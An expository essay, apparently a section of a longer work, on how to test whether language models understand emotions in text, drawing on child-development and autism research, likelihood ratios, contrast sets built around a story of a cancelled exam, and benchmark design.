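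Readers can recognise a character's feelings without sharing them. Mouw and colleagues asked 98 children aged about 11 and 84 young adults to read short stories and rate the feelings involved. Both groups recognised that the characters in the unhappy stories felt bad, but the children reported feeling fairly neutral themselves.

### Texts that contain no feelings

Understanding emotions is not necessary for understanding texts in general. Someone can understand a proof that there is no largest prime number by seeing why each step follows from the ones before, without thinking about anyone's feelings. Working out from a railway timetable which train arrives before nine doesn't require understanding emotions either.

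Making sense of a timetable may require knowing why people catch trains. That is knowledge of what passengers want, and a reader can have it without knowing that they will be annoyed by a delay or relieved when the train comes.

Understanding emotions is much closer to necessary for following a story. A reader who doesn't realise that Amy is disappointed about her college applications has missed much of the point. Understanding is usually a matter of degree, though, and the same reader might correctly report which college accepted her.

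### Evidence from autistic readers

Research on autism offers some evidence about whether people can have one of the two abilities without the other. Autistic people vary greatly as readers, so the findings below describe averages.

Brown, Oram-Cardy and Johnson (2013), in *A Meta-analysis of the Reading Comprehension Skills of Individuals on the Autism Spectrum*, combined 36 studies. On average, autistic readers scored 0.7 standard deviations below comparison groups, but some of the earlier research reviewed in the paper found no difference, or even particular strengths. Autistic readers had more trouble understanding texts that required a lot of social knowledge than texts that required little. Knowledge of word meanings and skill at recognising words were the best predictors of their comprehension, and each explained more than half of the variation. Brown and colleagues conclude that a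 diagnosis of autism alone does not predict poor comprehension.

Bodner, Engelhardt and colleagues (2015) tested autistic participants and a comparison group on inferences about physical causes, mental states and emotions. The autistic participants had more difficulty, particularly with emotions.

Autistic readers often have no trouble with other inferences. *Inferential Processing in Autistic and Non-Autistic Readers*, a review by Howard, Martin and colleagues (2026), reports that autistic adults are as accurate as others at inferring from "James stopped eating meat" that James used to eat it. They also process sentences about what would have happened if things had been different at least as quickly as other adults. The review suggests that autistic readers have difficulty mainly with inferences that draw on knowledge of the world or of other people's minds, and that this difficulty varies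 with age and language skills.

So some readers find emotions hard but understand other things in a text well. This only partly supports the conclusion from proofs and timetables, because finding emotions harder than other people do is far from being unable to understand them.

One experiment that Howard and colleagues describe complicates even the claim about difficulty. Autistic and non-autistic readers both slowed down at phrases that clashed with a character's implied emotion, but the autistic readers were less accurate when asked directly about that emotion. When more text separated the clue to the emotion from the clashing phrase, only the non-autistic readers still slowed down. Perhaps the autistic readers had inferred the emotion but had trouble keeping it in mind. Either way, a wrong answer to a direct question did not mean that the reader had missed the emotion entirely.

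Language models seem to have the opposite profile, since Chlapanis and colleagues found that they seldom mention feelings unless asked. A test made only of direct questions could therefore underestimate some people and overestimate models. Nothing suggests, however, that models and autistic readers process text in similar ways.

### What children learn about emotions, and when

Even if understanding emotions isn't necessary for reading in general, it might be sufficient. Recognising an emotion is not sufficient, since children can recognise one without understanding what causes it.

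Pons, Harris and de Rosnay (2004) gave the Test of Emotion Comprehension to 100 children aged 3 to 11. Grazzani, Ornaghi and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Relation Between Emotion Understanding and Theory of Mind in Children* that an examiner shows the child a cartoon, reads out a sentence or short story about it, and asks the child to point to the face that shows how the character feels. The test covers nine components of emotion understanding, which children tend to master in three phases.

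| Phase | Approximate age | What children come to understand |
|---|---|---|
| External | 3 to 6 | Which face shows which emotion; which situations cause it; how a reminder can bring back a past emotion |
| Mental | 7 to 9 | How desires affect emotions; how beliefs affect them; that people can hide what they feel |
| Reflective | 9 to 11 | That emotions can be mixed; how people can control them by thinking; how moral considerations affect them |

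(Accounts of the phases differ slightly. This one follows the summary by Richard and colleagues, whose own study is described below, while Grazzani and colleagues put desires in the first phase and reminders in the second.)

Recognising an emotion and knowing which situations cause it belong to the same phase, so the phases alone don't show that the two are separate steps. *The development of specific emotion comprehension components in 1285 preschool children* (Richard, Cavadini and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In one task, children heard a word such as "angry" and picked the matching face from five. In another, they heard about a situation, such as a boy getting a birthday present, saw a picture in which the boy's face was blank, and picked the face that showed how he would feel. Each task had five items, so a child who guessed would score 1 out of 5 on average.

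| Age | Matching a face to an emotion word | Choosing the emotion a situation would cause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.43 | 1.82 |
| 4 | 4.27 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 4.61 | 3.49 |

Among three-year-olds, 86% could pick out an angry face, but only 35% chose anger for the situation that should cause it. Joy was easier, and by age five there was almost no gap, with 97% finding the joyful face and 94% choosing joy for the situation. Richard and colleagues point out that matching an emotion to a situation also demands more memory, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, a three-year-old's ability to pick out an angry face doesn't show that the child knows what makes people angry.

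An angry face is a cue much like the word "devastated" in a message. The task about situations is closer to the question about Alfonso and his departing supervisor, because the emotion has to be inferred from the event. But a child could pass that task by learning that presents make people happy, and still not understand a boy who hates his present. To tell apart the two students whose exam was cancelled, a reader has to know how the same event affects people who want different things, which the table places in a later phase.

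A wrong answer on these later items can also mislead. *The Relationship between Emotion Comprehension and Internalizing and Externalizing Behavior* notes that children in Germany and Italy often chose "just alright" on the items about desires and beliefs, where the test expected "happy". The researchers adjusted the scoring, presumably because a child can understand the story and still give that answer.

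We have no reason to expect language models to acquire these abilities in the same order as children. A model is trained on a great deal of text about mixed feelings and doesn't have to learn to recognise emotions in faces first. The children's results show only that the abilities are separate enough to need separate tests.

### From Amy's disappointment to a lease

Full emotion understanding, which includes knowing how a feeling would change, guarantees some understanding of the text. To explain why Amy is disappointed and what would have pleased her, a reader must know which college she wanted and which one accepted her. But this covers only the parts of the story that affect her feelings. A five-year-old who knows why the boy with the present is happy would not understand a lease, and neither would many adults who can explain every quarrel in a novel. Understanding emotions is therefore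 not enough to understand texts in general.

Success with emotions could still be a useful sign of wider understanding, as it is in children. In *Individual differences in children's emotion understanding*, Pons, Lawson and colleagues (2003) tested 80 children aged 4 to 11. Age and language ability together explained 72% of the variation in the children's emotion understanding. Language ability alone explained 27%, age alone explained 20%, and the rest of the 72% was shared between them. Among the 389 children in the study by Grazzani and colleagues, those who understood emotions better also tended to have larger vocabularies and a better grasp of what other people believe.

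Part of the reason is that the emotion test consists of spoken stories, so a child with poor language may fail it without having any trouble with emotions. Children also learn about words and about people at the same time, often from the same conversations. Models learn differently, and according to the work on potemkin understanding, abilities that occur together in people may not do so in a model. We therefore can't use a correlation found in children to judge how much a model's score is worth.

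### How far a result should change our minds

A better way to judge the worth of a score is to ask how likely the same result would be if the model did not understand. Suppose a model either understands the emotions in a text or relies on surface cues. The rule for updating the odds that it understands is

odds after = odds before × *P*(result | understands) / *P*(result | relies on cues).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the result is almost as likely either way and should hardly change anyone's mind.

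The following figures are invented. On an ordinary label test, a model that understands passes 90% of the time and a model that relies on cues passes 80% of the time. On a test where the cues point to the wrong answer, those rates are 80% and 10%. Before either test, there is a 50% chance that the model understands.

| Test | Result | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model understands |
|---|---|---|---|
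| Label test | Pass | 0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125 | 53% |
| Label test | Fail | 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Misleading cues | Pass | 0.80 / 0.10 = 8 | 89% |
| Misleading cues | Fail | 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22 | 18% |

The first percentage comes from multiplying the even odds (1 to 1) by 1.125, which gives odds of 1.125 to 1, or a chance of 1.125 / 2.125 = 53%. A pass on the label test barely changes the odds, while a pass on the test with misleading cues makes understanding much more likely, even though models that understand do better on the label test.

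If the label test is fair, failing it is stronger evidence than passing it, because a model that understands rarely fails. But the answer key might be so strict that a model that understands fails 20% of the time, perhaps by answering "joy" for Alfonso. If a model that doesn't understand fails equally often, the likelihood ratio for a failure is 1, and a failure is no evidence either way.

Repeating a weak test adds only limited evidence. Even if the results were independent, it would take 18 passes on label tests to provide as much evidence as one pass on the test with misleading cues. The results aren't independent, because a program that labels one message correctly by spotting "devastated" will label similar messages correctly in the same way.

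The starting probability matters too. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the model understands should raise that to 11% if it passes the label test, or to 47% if it passes the test with misleading cues. Someone who is certain, as Searle is, that running a program can never amount to understanding starts at zero, and no result can change that.

The calculation so far is about understanding emotions. For reading in general, a third possibility matters, which is a model that understands emotions but cannot follow a lease. Suppose we start with equal chances, one in three, that a model understands texts in general, understands only emotions, or relies on cues. The first two kinds of model both pass the test with misleading cues 80% of the time, and the third passes 10% of the time. After a pass, the chances are

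0.8 / 1.7 = 47%,  0.8 / 1.7 = 47%  and  0.1 / 1.7 = 6%.

The chance that the model understands texts in general has risen from 33% to 47%, but only because the model is now unlikely to be relying on cues. It is still just as likely that the model understands only emotions. Passing more emotion tests would bring both chances closer to 50% but never above it. Asking a few questions about a text that doesn't involve emotions, such as a lease, could show which is more likely.

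### What emotion results can say about other claims

Success on a demanding emotion test is good evidence that a model can combine facts from different parts of a text, as Amy's story requires. Many other texts require the same ability, such as a lease in which one clause lets a tenant leave early and another sets a charge for doing so. Success therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the model grasps meaning more widely, and it is strong evidence against the claim that the model can react only to individual words.

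Failure to recognise emotions is most damaging to the claim that a model understands everything it reads, because stories about people are a large part of what anyone reads. Repeated failure on clear questions is enough to refute that claim, whereas no number of successes with stories could establish it. But a model that misjudges a character's feelings may still follow a proof without difficulty.

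Success or failure at recognising emotions doesn't settle whether a model's words are grounded in the world, or whether it feels anything. It also reveals little about skills that stories seldom require, such as checking a calculation or keeping track of defined terms over forty pages. A company that wants a model to check leases therefore has to test it on leases.

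## Tests that could tell labelling from understanding

The likelihood ratios for emotion tests favoured a test whose surface cues point to the wrong answer, but those ratios came from invented pass rates. Researchers have built similar tests for other kinds of reading. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends taking a question from an existing test and editing the text slightly so that the right answer changes. The paper calls the resulting group of similar questions a contrast set.

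One example asks how often a man called Tom drinks. In the original version he is "a dissolute alcoholic", so "every other night" is a likely answer. In the edited version he "keeps very healthy habits", so the same answer is unlikely. A program that has only learned which answers usually go with questions about drinking will respond the same way to both versions.

Gardner and colleagues edited questions from ten datasets, and strong models of the time did worse on the edited questions in all ten. On a reading test that involves numbers, the model's score fell from 80 to 54, and it answered an original question and all its edited versions correctly in only 39% of cases. The edits don't seem to have made the questions much harder for people. On four of the datasets, members of the research team who had not written the edits scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited questions.

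### A test built from the cancelled exam

A contrast set for emotion could start with this story about a prepared student:

> By ten o'clock, Daniel was in tears. The university had emailed about the next day's exam. It was cancelled, when everyone had thought it was going ahead. He had revised every day for three months and wanted to get it over with.

The model has to say how Daniel feels about the news, choosing from "relieved", "frustrated", "disappointed", "anxious", "proud" and "guilty". "Frustrated" and "disappointed" are both good answers, but the model could reach either from the words "in tears" alone. Seven more items help show whether it did.

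1. Different event, same emotional wording. The third sentence becomes "It was going ahead, when everyone had thought it was cancelled."
2. Different wording, same event. The story becomes "It was a lovely warm evening, and Daniel's flatmates were laughing in the garden. The university had emailed to call off the next day's exam, to everyone's surprise. He had gone over the material daily since the spring and was hoping to be finished with it."
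3. Different wish. The original ends "and wanted more time" instead of "and wanted to get it over with".
4. Different event and different wish. The exam is going ahead, and Daniel wanted more time.
5. A second upsetting event. After the first sentence, the original gains "Outside, a thief was riding away on his bike, which he would not miss until morning." The question is what Daniel is crying about.
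6. What would have changed the feeling. The model changes one fact about Daniel in the original so that the same email would have relieved him.
7. What happens next. The model reads the original and item 3, both without the sentence about tears. For each, it says whether Daniel is more likely to ask for the earliest possible new date or to go back to the chapters he finds hardest.

| Item | A reader who understands | A reader relying on cues | Why the answers differ |
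|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Frustrated or disappointed | The same | They don't, because the tears and the event point the same way |
| 1. Different event | Relieved | Frustrated or disappointed | Daniel is still in tears, but he has got what he wanted |
| 2. Different wording | Frustrated or disappointed | Relieved or proud | The cheerful words are about the evening, not the news |
| 3. Different wish | Relieved | Frustrated or disappointed | The same news now suits him |
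| 4. Different event and wish | Anxious, frustrated or disappointed | Frustrated or disappointed | They may not, but this item catches a program that answers "relieved" after any edit |
| 5. Second event | The exam | The bike | Daniel doesn't know about the theft |
| 6. What would have changed it | He wanted more time, or had fallen behind | He was in a good mood that evening | A good mood goes with relief but doesn't make the news welcome |
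| 7. What happens next | The new date in the original, the chapters in item 3 | The chapters both times | Revision goes with exams, whatever Daniel wants |

The fifth item is based on Kenny's idea that people cannot be upset about something they don't know about. The theft also appears right beside the tears, so a program that guesses causes from their position in the text would pick the theft first.

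The original and items 1, 3 and 4 cover every combination of two events and two wishes.

| | Wants to get it over with | Wants more time |
|---|---|---|
| Exam cancelled | Upset | Relieved |
| Exam going ahead | Relieved | Upset |

A program like Program B, which adds up separate contributions, cannot get all four right. Suppose it gives the cancellation a score *c*, the exam going ahead *g*, the wish to get it over with *o* and the wish for more time *m*, and answers "relieved" when the total is above zero. To get the two upset cases right, it needs

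*c* + *o* < 0  and  *g* + *m* < 0,

so all four scores must add up to less than zero. To get the two relieved cases right, it needs

*g* + *o* > 0  and  *c* + *m* > 0,

so the same four scores must add up to more than zero. No set of scores can do both. A program that only counts words does worse still. The sentences about the exam being cancelled and going ahead contain exactly the same words in a different order, so it has to give the same answer to both and can get at most two of the four right.

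### Predicting what someone will do

Questions like the one about what Daniel does next have been hard for models. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses two-sentence stories in which a character is unaware of something important. In one, Mary picks up a can of mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till. Models answered questions about whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable.

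In the study's updated results, GPT-5 correctly identified what the character knew in 98.5% of the stories, but correctly predicted what the character would do in only 64.4%, where guessing would score 50%. It judged the behaviour correctly in 40% of cases. Many other models scored below 50% on predicting behaviour, so they were often choosing what somebody who knew about the mould would do.

Reminding a model of its own answer about what the character knew greatly improved its predictions of behaviour, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67% to 97%. Claude could evidently use the information once reminded of it. In Daniel's test, the questions about his feelings and about what he does next should therefore be in separate conversations, because an answer of "frustrated" to the first would act as a reminder.

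Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave the same stories to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The model recognised what characters knew 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. They recommend reporting the two abilities separately because the overall score, 51.5%, does not show this gap. Gu and colleagues had found a smaller gap for this model, 88.1% against 38.5%, perhaps because the two studies collected answers differently. Anyone comparing models on Daniel's story should therefore collect all their answers in the same way.

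These studies are about knowledge, not emotion, and they don't include the strongest models of late 2026. *AffectWorld* (2026) connects emotion with behaviour more directly. In one of its tasks, a model gets the same scene and events twice, with only a character's emotion changed, and generates a video of what happens next each time. To score well, it must make each video plausible for its own emotion and less plausible for the other.

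### Making the result mean something

Even well-designed questions can give a misleading score. Bean and colleagues drew eight recommendations, with checklists, from their review of benchmarks, and several apply directly to Daniel's test.

The stories have to be new. Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of benchmarks reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may have seen in training. They give the example of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Models did markedly worse when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind. Once Daniel's story is online, models may see it in training too, so the researchers should keep some sets unpublished.

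They also need many sets on different subjects, since a model could learn a rule that works only for exams. Losing a job would be a good second subject, as *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (Zhan, Ong and Li, 2023) suggests. Someone who loses a job may feel regret if it was their own fault, anger if it was unfair, or relief if the workplace was miserable. The stories should describe the facts behind such judgements without using words like "unfair", because appraisal words can be surface cues too. In *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, some models gave high ratings for anger whenever the text said that a person saw the situation as unfair, whatever the outcome.

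Researchers should run a simple word-based program on the whole test and check that it fails. *AIPsy-Affect* pairs emotional stories with neutral ones that have the same characters and setting. In one emotional story, a man discovers that his brother has emptied his daughter's college fund. In the neutral version, he reads that the fund has grown by 4%. No story names its emotion, but a program that adds up scores for positive and negative words still gave the emotional and neutral stories different totals because of words such as "death" and "wrong".

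That program was useless for telling the emotions apart because it typically scored the stories about rage and grief as slightly positive and those about admiration as negative. For Daniel's test, it matters whether a word-based program can give the right answers, not whether it can detect some difference in the wording. A second program should see only the answer options, in case the right ones are longer or usually come first.

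Test writers should not use a model's mistakes to decide which edits to keep. The students who reworded comments until BERT failed produced a hard test for BERT, but Gardner and colleagues warn that this method ties a test to the peculiarities of one model. They prefer edits by people who know the subject well, and most of their own edits took one to three minutes each.

People have to answer the questions as well. Each person should read only one version of a story, because anyone who sees two will notice the edit. For the same reason, the model should get each version in a new conversation. People's answers will vary. Even two linguistics students whom Zhan and colleagues had trained to rate appraisals in posts about the pandemic differed by an average of 1.7 points on a nine-point scale.

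Bean and colleagues recommend scoring subjective answers in a way that reflects how readers' answers vary. One way is to accept any answer that at least a fifth of readers choose. Suppose a story is changed so that the feeling should shift from disappointment to relief. If readers' answers make "disappointed" acceptable for both versions, the researchers should discard the pair, because a model could sensibly give the same answer to both.

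The main score should be the share of complete sets, which Gardner and colleagues call contrast consistency. A program that always answers "frustrated" gets several of Daniel's questions right but never a whole set. This is a strict standard. Daniel's set has nine questions, counting two for what happens next, so a reader who is right 90% of the time on each would complete only

0.9⁹ ≈ 39%

of such sets if the mistakes were independent. People will make mistakes too, so the model's share has to be compared with theirs and not with 100%. The researchers should also report each item separately, since a model that fails only on what Daniel does next has a different problem from one that ignores what he wants.

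Researchers should set the pass mark before testing any model, as Gardner and colleagues advise. For example, a model might pass if it completes at least as many sets as the average reader, allowing for sampling error. If a model completes 80% of 100 sets, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and with 400 sets it is about 4. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

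Even a careful test may cover too little. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how model evaluations go wrong, notes that a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a hundred careful sets about disappointment would provide little evidence of whether a model understands guilt.

### Asking why someone in a picture is upset

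An existing benchmark, *Why We Feel* (Lin, Sun and colleagues, 2025), instead asks models to explain emotions. It contains 1,615 images of people showing fairly simple emotions and 50 more complicated scenes. (It is separate from the study of customer reviews with a similar title.) Each question names the emotion. For example, one asks what might have made a man holding a rainbow flag "so excited and joyful". The score is the share of triggers on a prepared list that the model mentions, and another language model checks for matches.

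Given only the image and the question, Claude 3 Haiku did best on the simpler images, with about 63%, and GPT-4o scored about 50%. On the complicated scenes, GPT-4o did best, with 39%, and Claude 3 Haiku fell to 24%.

Lin and colleagues were right to look beyond labels, but the lists of triggers are a problem. For a picture of an angry woman, the list includes a "service issue", an "unpleasant environment" and dissatisfaction with the food. Those are reasonable guesses about any angry customer in a restaurant, but nobody asked the woman why she was angry. A model that recognised only a restaurant and an angry face could make the same guesses. The score counts how many listed triggers the model finds, so it doesn't penalise a model for adding wrong ones.

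Models drafted each list by asking and answering a series of questions about the image, and four people then corrected the drafts. Lin and colleagues later tested this question-and-answer method on the simpler images, where it scored 69%, the highest score in the study. Some of that advantage probably comes from the method's use in drafting the lists it was scored against.

Llama 3, a text-only model, received a written caption instead of the image. It scored 45%, which beat two of the models that received both the image and the caption. A good caption may contain most of the information needed to answer, so this doesn't show that Llama 3 was guessing. Giving a model only the questions would show how well it can score by guessing.

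A contrast set would make the task harder. Two pictures could show the same woman with the same expression, but in one a waiter is spilling soup on her and in the other a friend is arriving an hour late. A model that gives the same list of restaurant complaints for both has not used the event.

### Why a change of answer is stronger evidence than an explanation

Language models can easily produce fluent explanations. In 2023, human judges in Zhan and colleagues' study rated ChatGPT's written reasons for its appraisal ratings about as highly as people's. In *Why We Feel*, the models' longer answers were about equally coherent, scoring between 80 and 86 on a measure of how similar their sentences were to each other. Qwen-VL-Chat found the fewest triggers on the simpler images, yet its answers were among the more coherent.

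A model can write a sensible explanation for almost any label. If it wrongly calls Daniel frustrated when he wanted more time, it can explain that months of revision have gone to waste. A plausible explanation is therefore little evidence of understanding, since models with and without understanding are both likely to produce one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Changing only what Daniel wants is a better test, because the two kinds of model should then give different answers.

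The difference also appeared in the potemkin experiment, where models that had defined a concept correctly often failed to use it. Explanations still matter because, on Hills's account, being able to explain something in one's own words is part of understanding it. A model that changes its answers correctly but can never explain why would lack that part.

An explanation is better evidence when it can be proved wrong. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the idea that someone who reads a model's reasoning about one question should be able to predict its answer to a changed version. If a model's explanation is that Daniel is frustrated because he wanted to get the exam over with, its answer should change when the text is edited so that he wanted more time. If the answer stays the same, the explanation was a poor account of how the model chose the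 label.

The item about what would have changed Daniel's feeling can work the same way. Researchers put the change the model suggests into the story and ask for the emotion in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used this method with predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. Seven models first made a prediction, then changed the details to reverse it.

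When they weren't asked to keep changes small, the models usually succeeded by changing far too much. To turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 often chose the largest house the experiment allowed. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the success rate on income fell from an average of 97% to 36%, meaning that most of the small changes didn't alter the model's prediction.

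These were predictions from a few numbers, and models may do better with stories about people. But the study is a good reason to check a claim like "he would have been relieved if he had wanted more time" before accepting it. Passing the check shows only that the model is consistent with itself, so human readers still have to agree that the change would have relieved Daniel.

### What each view predicts

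People who call emotion labels hollow should expect a model to do well on the original stories and badly on complete sets. It would base its answers on the tears when the event changes and on the cheerful evening when the wording changes. If a model completed about as many new sets as people do, while the word-based program failed, these critics would have to accept that its labels depend on events. They could still reasonably ask whether the model uses the same ability in ordinary conversation, since Sun and colleagues found that models that labelled emotions well did not always respond well to a changed explanation.

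Those who treat correct emotion judgements as evidence of understanding predict that strong models will complete about as many sets as people do. They should also count it as evidence against understanding if people find the stories easy but a model with a high score on emotional intelligence tests keeps giving the same answer whatever Daniel wants. A single failed item would matter less, particularly the one about what Daniel does next, because the model might get it right with a reminder.

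Gardner and colleagues caution that a contrast set can show that a model lacks an ability but cannot confirm that it has one, because nobody can write every possible edit. Any exam has the same limit. But supporters of the second view need only a result that would be unlikely if the model relied on cues. Activation patching could add evidence by testing whether changing the model's internal representation of what Daniel wants changes the label.

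The two sides could therefore agree on the stories and the pass mark in advance, and one of them would probably have to revise its position after seeing the results.

None of these tests would refute the view that text alone cannot supply meaning. With a good enough rulebook, Searle's man in the room could complete every set and still understand no Chinese. Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form will eventually fail. If a model completed many sets in a row, they could reply that it was trained on more than form, or that the task doesn't require a grasp of meaning.
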